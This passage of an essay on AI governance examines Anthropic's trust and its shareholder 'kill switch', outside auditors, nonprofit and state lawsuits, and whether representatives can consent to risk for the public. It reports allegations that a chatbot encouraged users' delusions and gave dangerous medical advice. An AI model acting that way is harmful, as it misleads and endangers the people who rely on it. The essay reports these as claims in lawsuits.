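Representatives may become reckless or lazy if nobody can remove them, and timid if the firm can easily do so. Anthropic tried to find a middle way. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a process that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". Fried expects it to make the trustees back down before investors become angry enough to use it, and he thinks this is why the arrangement is workable.

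The switch looks less attractive to the town. If the gas firm's investors could dismiss the safety representative whenever she cost them too much, she would be most likely to lose her job when she asked for the most expensive repair. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

The terms have also been hard to check. In early October, loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust, since converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The override mechanism therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. After reading the later filing, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders will get a class of stock that votes only on a few matters.

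If Mowshowitz is right, the power to undo the trustees' decisions has shifted from outside investors toward Anthropic's staff. Fried was thinking of outside investors, but the filing warns buyers of the public shares that they will generally be unable to affect any vote. OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to quit, whereas Anthropic's staff could help reverse the trustees' decisions by voting. Many of them joined because they worry about AI, so they may be better judges than a pension fund, but they also own shares in the company and so have a financial interest in the outcome.

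People outside the company probably can't sue trustees who neglect their duty. Anthropic's legal advisers say the company can sue, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this curious, because shareholders are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something that is unsafe but profitable.

### How good intentions wear away

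The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up their social commitments over time. They reject Friedman's view that firms should pursue only profit, partly because harm is often cheaper to prevent than to repair. For example, the gas firm's shareholders couldn't bring back 2,000 people by giving their dividends to the town.

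Suppose the gas firm has built the safer design and its shares are worth $400 million. A buyer offers $405 million, planning to switch to the cheaper design and save $1 million a year. A woman who owns 0.01% of the firm would gain $500 by selling. She would happily give up $500 to keep the town safe, but her shares almost certainly won't decide the outcome. If she refuses and the others accept, she misses out on the money and the town is in danger anyway. So she sells, and so do thousands of other decent people. Directors who foresee this and want to keep their jobs may switch to the cheaper design before any buyer appears. Many directors also believe, rightly or wrongly, that the law requires them to maximise the value of the shares.

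Anthropic and OpenAI have both largely blocked hostile takeovers. A hostile buyer could purchase every public share in Anthropic and still have only 49.9% of the votes and no say over most of the board. At OpenAI, the nonprofit appoints the directors. Hart and Zingales themselves suggest similar defences, including shares with unequal voting rights and boards like those of charitable foundations.

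*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these defences guard against the wrong people. An AI developer depends heavily on a few scarce researchers and on the large technology companies that supply its computing power. It pays both partly in equity, making them what the article calls "superstakeholders". They don't need to win a shareholder vote, because they can threaten to leave or to stop supplying the company. Altman's return in 2023 fits this account well.

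Anthropic faces the same pressure. Amazon and Google hold stock that generally has no vote, but they remain important business partners, and Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. A company with bills that large can't go long without new sales, whoever elects its board. The founders also have a financial interest. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which each founder's shares would be worth about $20 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion.

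Neither structure does much about competitors, which Fried and Reiter expect to take up whatever a guarded firm abandons. Anthropic's six-week training delay is some evidence that a company under these pressures can still hold back. But Amodei, who announced the delay, was already worried, and a chief executive who wasn't worried would be a better test of the trust.

### Auditors whom the companies hire

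An outside auditor might seem more independent than a board or a trust. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so a company could choose its auditor a month before the standards are set.

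Financial auditing gives some idea of what can go wrong when managers choose who inspects their firm. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year amid an accounting scandal. Congress then required listed companies to have a committee of independent directors hire the auditor, and created a body to inspect auditors. If the gas firm's manager hires an inspector and decides whether to hire him again, the townspeople have reason to want similar rules.

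A good auditor could still help a great deal, because it may see things that trustees and journalists never will. But auditors normally report what they find and leave the decision to somebody else. The people at risk will learn nothing from reports that go only to the company, so auditors are much more useful when they also report to a regulator with the power to act.

### Four nonprofits against five developers

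People who have no say in a company's decisions can go to court. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI arm of SpaceX, in San Francisco Superior Court. CBS News names the plaintiffs as the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative. They want the court to block further development of the companies' most advanced models.

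The groups allege that the developers know their systems don't consistently behave as intended, and have no reliable way to control them. They also allege that the danger could grow as the companies hand AI research over to AI. Much of their case relies on the executives' own statements, including Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Public Citizen alleges in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) that the systems spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

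One of the groups' legal theories is unfair competition. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court forbid a business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and plaintiffs don't have to be competitors. The groups would have to persuade a judge that this covers a firm racing to build systems it admits it can't control. The law doesn't provide for damages, but that matters little if the aim is to prevent a disaster.

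The other theory is nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as a clean river or an open road. The townspeople could argue that the gas store interferes with their safety before it leaks, much as Lliuya argued about the lake above his house. A judge might find the danger too unlikely, as the court did in his case.

The groups say they are acting for everyone, but California law doesn't let them sue on that basis alone. Until 2004, anybody could bring an unfair competition case on the public's behalf. Some lawyers used this to threaten small shops over trivial breaches and collect settlements, and voters then changed the law to require private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves. The groups can't claim such a loss from human extinction, which is a future risk, so they plead that they diverted resources,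 meaning that they spent staff time and money on responding to the developers' conduct instead of on other work.

In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a loss of this kind from the California Medical Association, whose staff had spent time helping doctors deal with an insurer's policy. Money spent on the lawsuit doesn't count, since otherwise any group could qualify just by suing. Nuisance law also generally requires a private plaintiff to have an injury different in kind from everyone else's. This rule suits a blocked road, where one shopkeeper may lose all his customers, but it is strange for a danger that reaches everybody. The more evenly people share the danger, the harder it is for any one of them to sue over it.

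If the case survives, the groups could demand internal documents and question executives under oath, and a judge could order all five companies to stop. None of the other representatives can do as much. But judges may prefer to leave policy for an entire industry to lawmakers, as Laster did in the Meta case. The groups' claims are still allegations. Three weeks after the groups filed their complaint, the companies were still within the 30 days that California normally gives defendants to respond.

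### A state acting for its public

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT despite serious risks to users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages.

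A state that enforces its consumer laws doesn't have to show that it lost money or diverted staff, because protecting the public is already its job. Florida's voters can vote out an attorney general who sues too little or too much, but nobody outside the four nonprofits can replace their leaders.

But Florida has taken on a narrower danger than the nonprofits have. Most of the people it wants to protect use ChatGPT, so they have dealings with OpenAI and would count as stakeholders on nearly every test. If a user attacked someone with a chatbot's help, the victim would be an outsider, and the October complaints do mention violence. Still, a state bringing such a case doesn't have to show that AI might kill people who never use it, as the nonprofits more or less have to.

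Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI who now owns a rival, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. Whatever the merits of his claim, his position as a competitor makes him an awkward representative of the public.

| Representative | Who appoints it | What it can see | What it can stop | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
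| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Its own members | Whatever the company's board sees | A release, through its safety committee | Its own members, though attorneys general can sue |
| Anthropic's trust | Its own trustees | Advance notice of some actions, and whatever its directors may tell it | Nothing directly, but it can replace most directors | Apparently the founders and employees together |
| Auditors under the Accord | The companies | Whatever the companies agree to show | Normally nothing | The companies |
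| The four nonprofits | Themselves | Whatever a court orders the companies to disclose | Whatever a court will forbid | Nobody outside, though a judge can dismiss their case |
| Florida's attorney general | Florida's voters | The same as the nonprofits, plus any powers of investigation | Whatever a court will forbid | Florida's voters |

### Consent from a representative nobody chose

The attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI came closest to officially representing everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice explains that under state law its attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Only residents of Delaware, which has about a million people, can vote in its elections. In October 2025 the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that she did not object to the restructuring, but it would be odd to treat her decision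 as the agreement of 8 billion people.

Jennings didn't claim that they had. She used her position to obtain safeguards, and she didn't need permission from Peruvians to do that. Someone who sees gas drifting towards a sleeping lorry driver may wake him without asking first, but she may not accept $100 from the firm on his behalf and let him sleep. Trustees and safety committees can likewise protect people who never chose them, but they can accept a danger on those people's behalf only if those people have authorised it.

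The distinction is less clear in practice, because holding back can also lead to deaths, and patients waiting for a cure didn't choose OpenAI's committee either. So even a representative who only says no is sometimes choosing between groups of strangers. This is a good reason to leave the largest decisions to governments, where at least some of the patients have a vote.

Trustees could instead ask what people would accept if they understood the risk. Their answer might show that a risk is justified, since neither contractualists nor Hansson require everyone's actual agreement. But a trustee's opinion about what a farmer in Chad would accept is not the farmer's consent, and a company shouldn't present it as consent. Children not yet born can't consent, so trustees can only offer an opinion about what they would accept.

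People alive today could have more of a say than they do now. The California agreement shows why it matters who chooses their representatives. The attorney general signed it for the people of California, and besides its safety terms it includes OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in the state and several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue. Californians got something in return for the risk because they had a representative. Anthropic's trust had an empty seat in October, but its trustees fill vacancies themselves, and the four making the choice had all spent their careers in American institutions.

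The gas firm could do better fairly cheaply by letting the village elect one member of its safety committee, giving her the inspection reports and allowing her to shut the store if a valve looks unsafe. She still couldn't consent on behalf of a neighbour who had voted against her, but the neighbour could try to vote her out.
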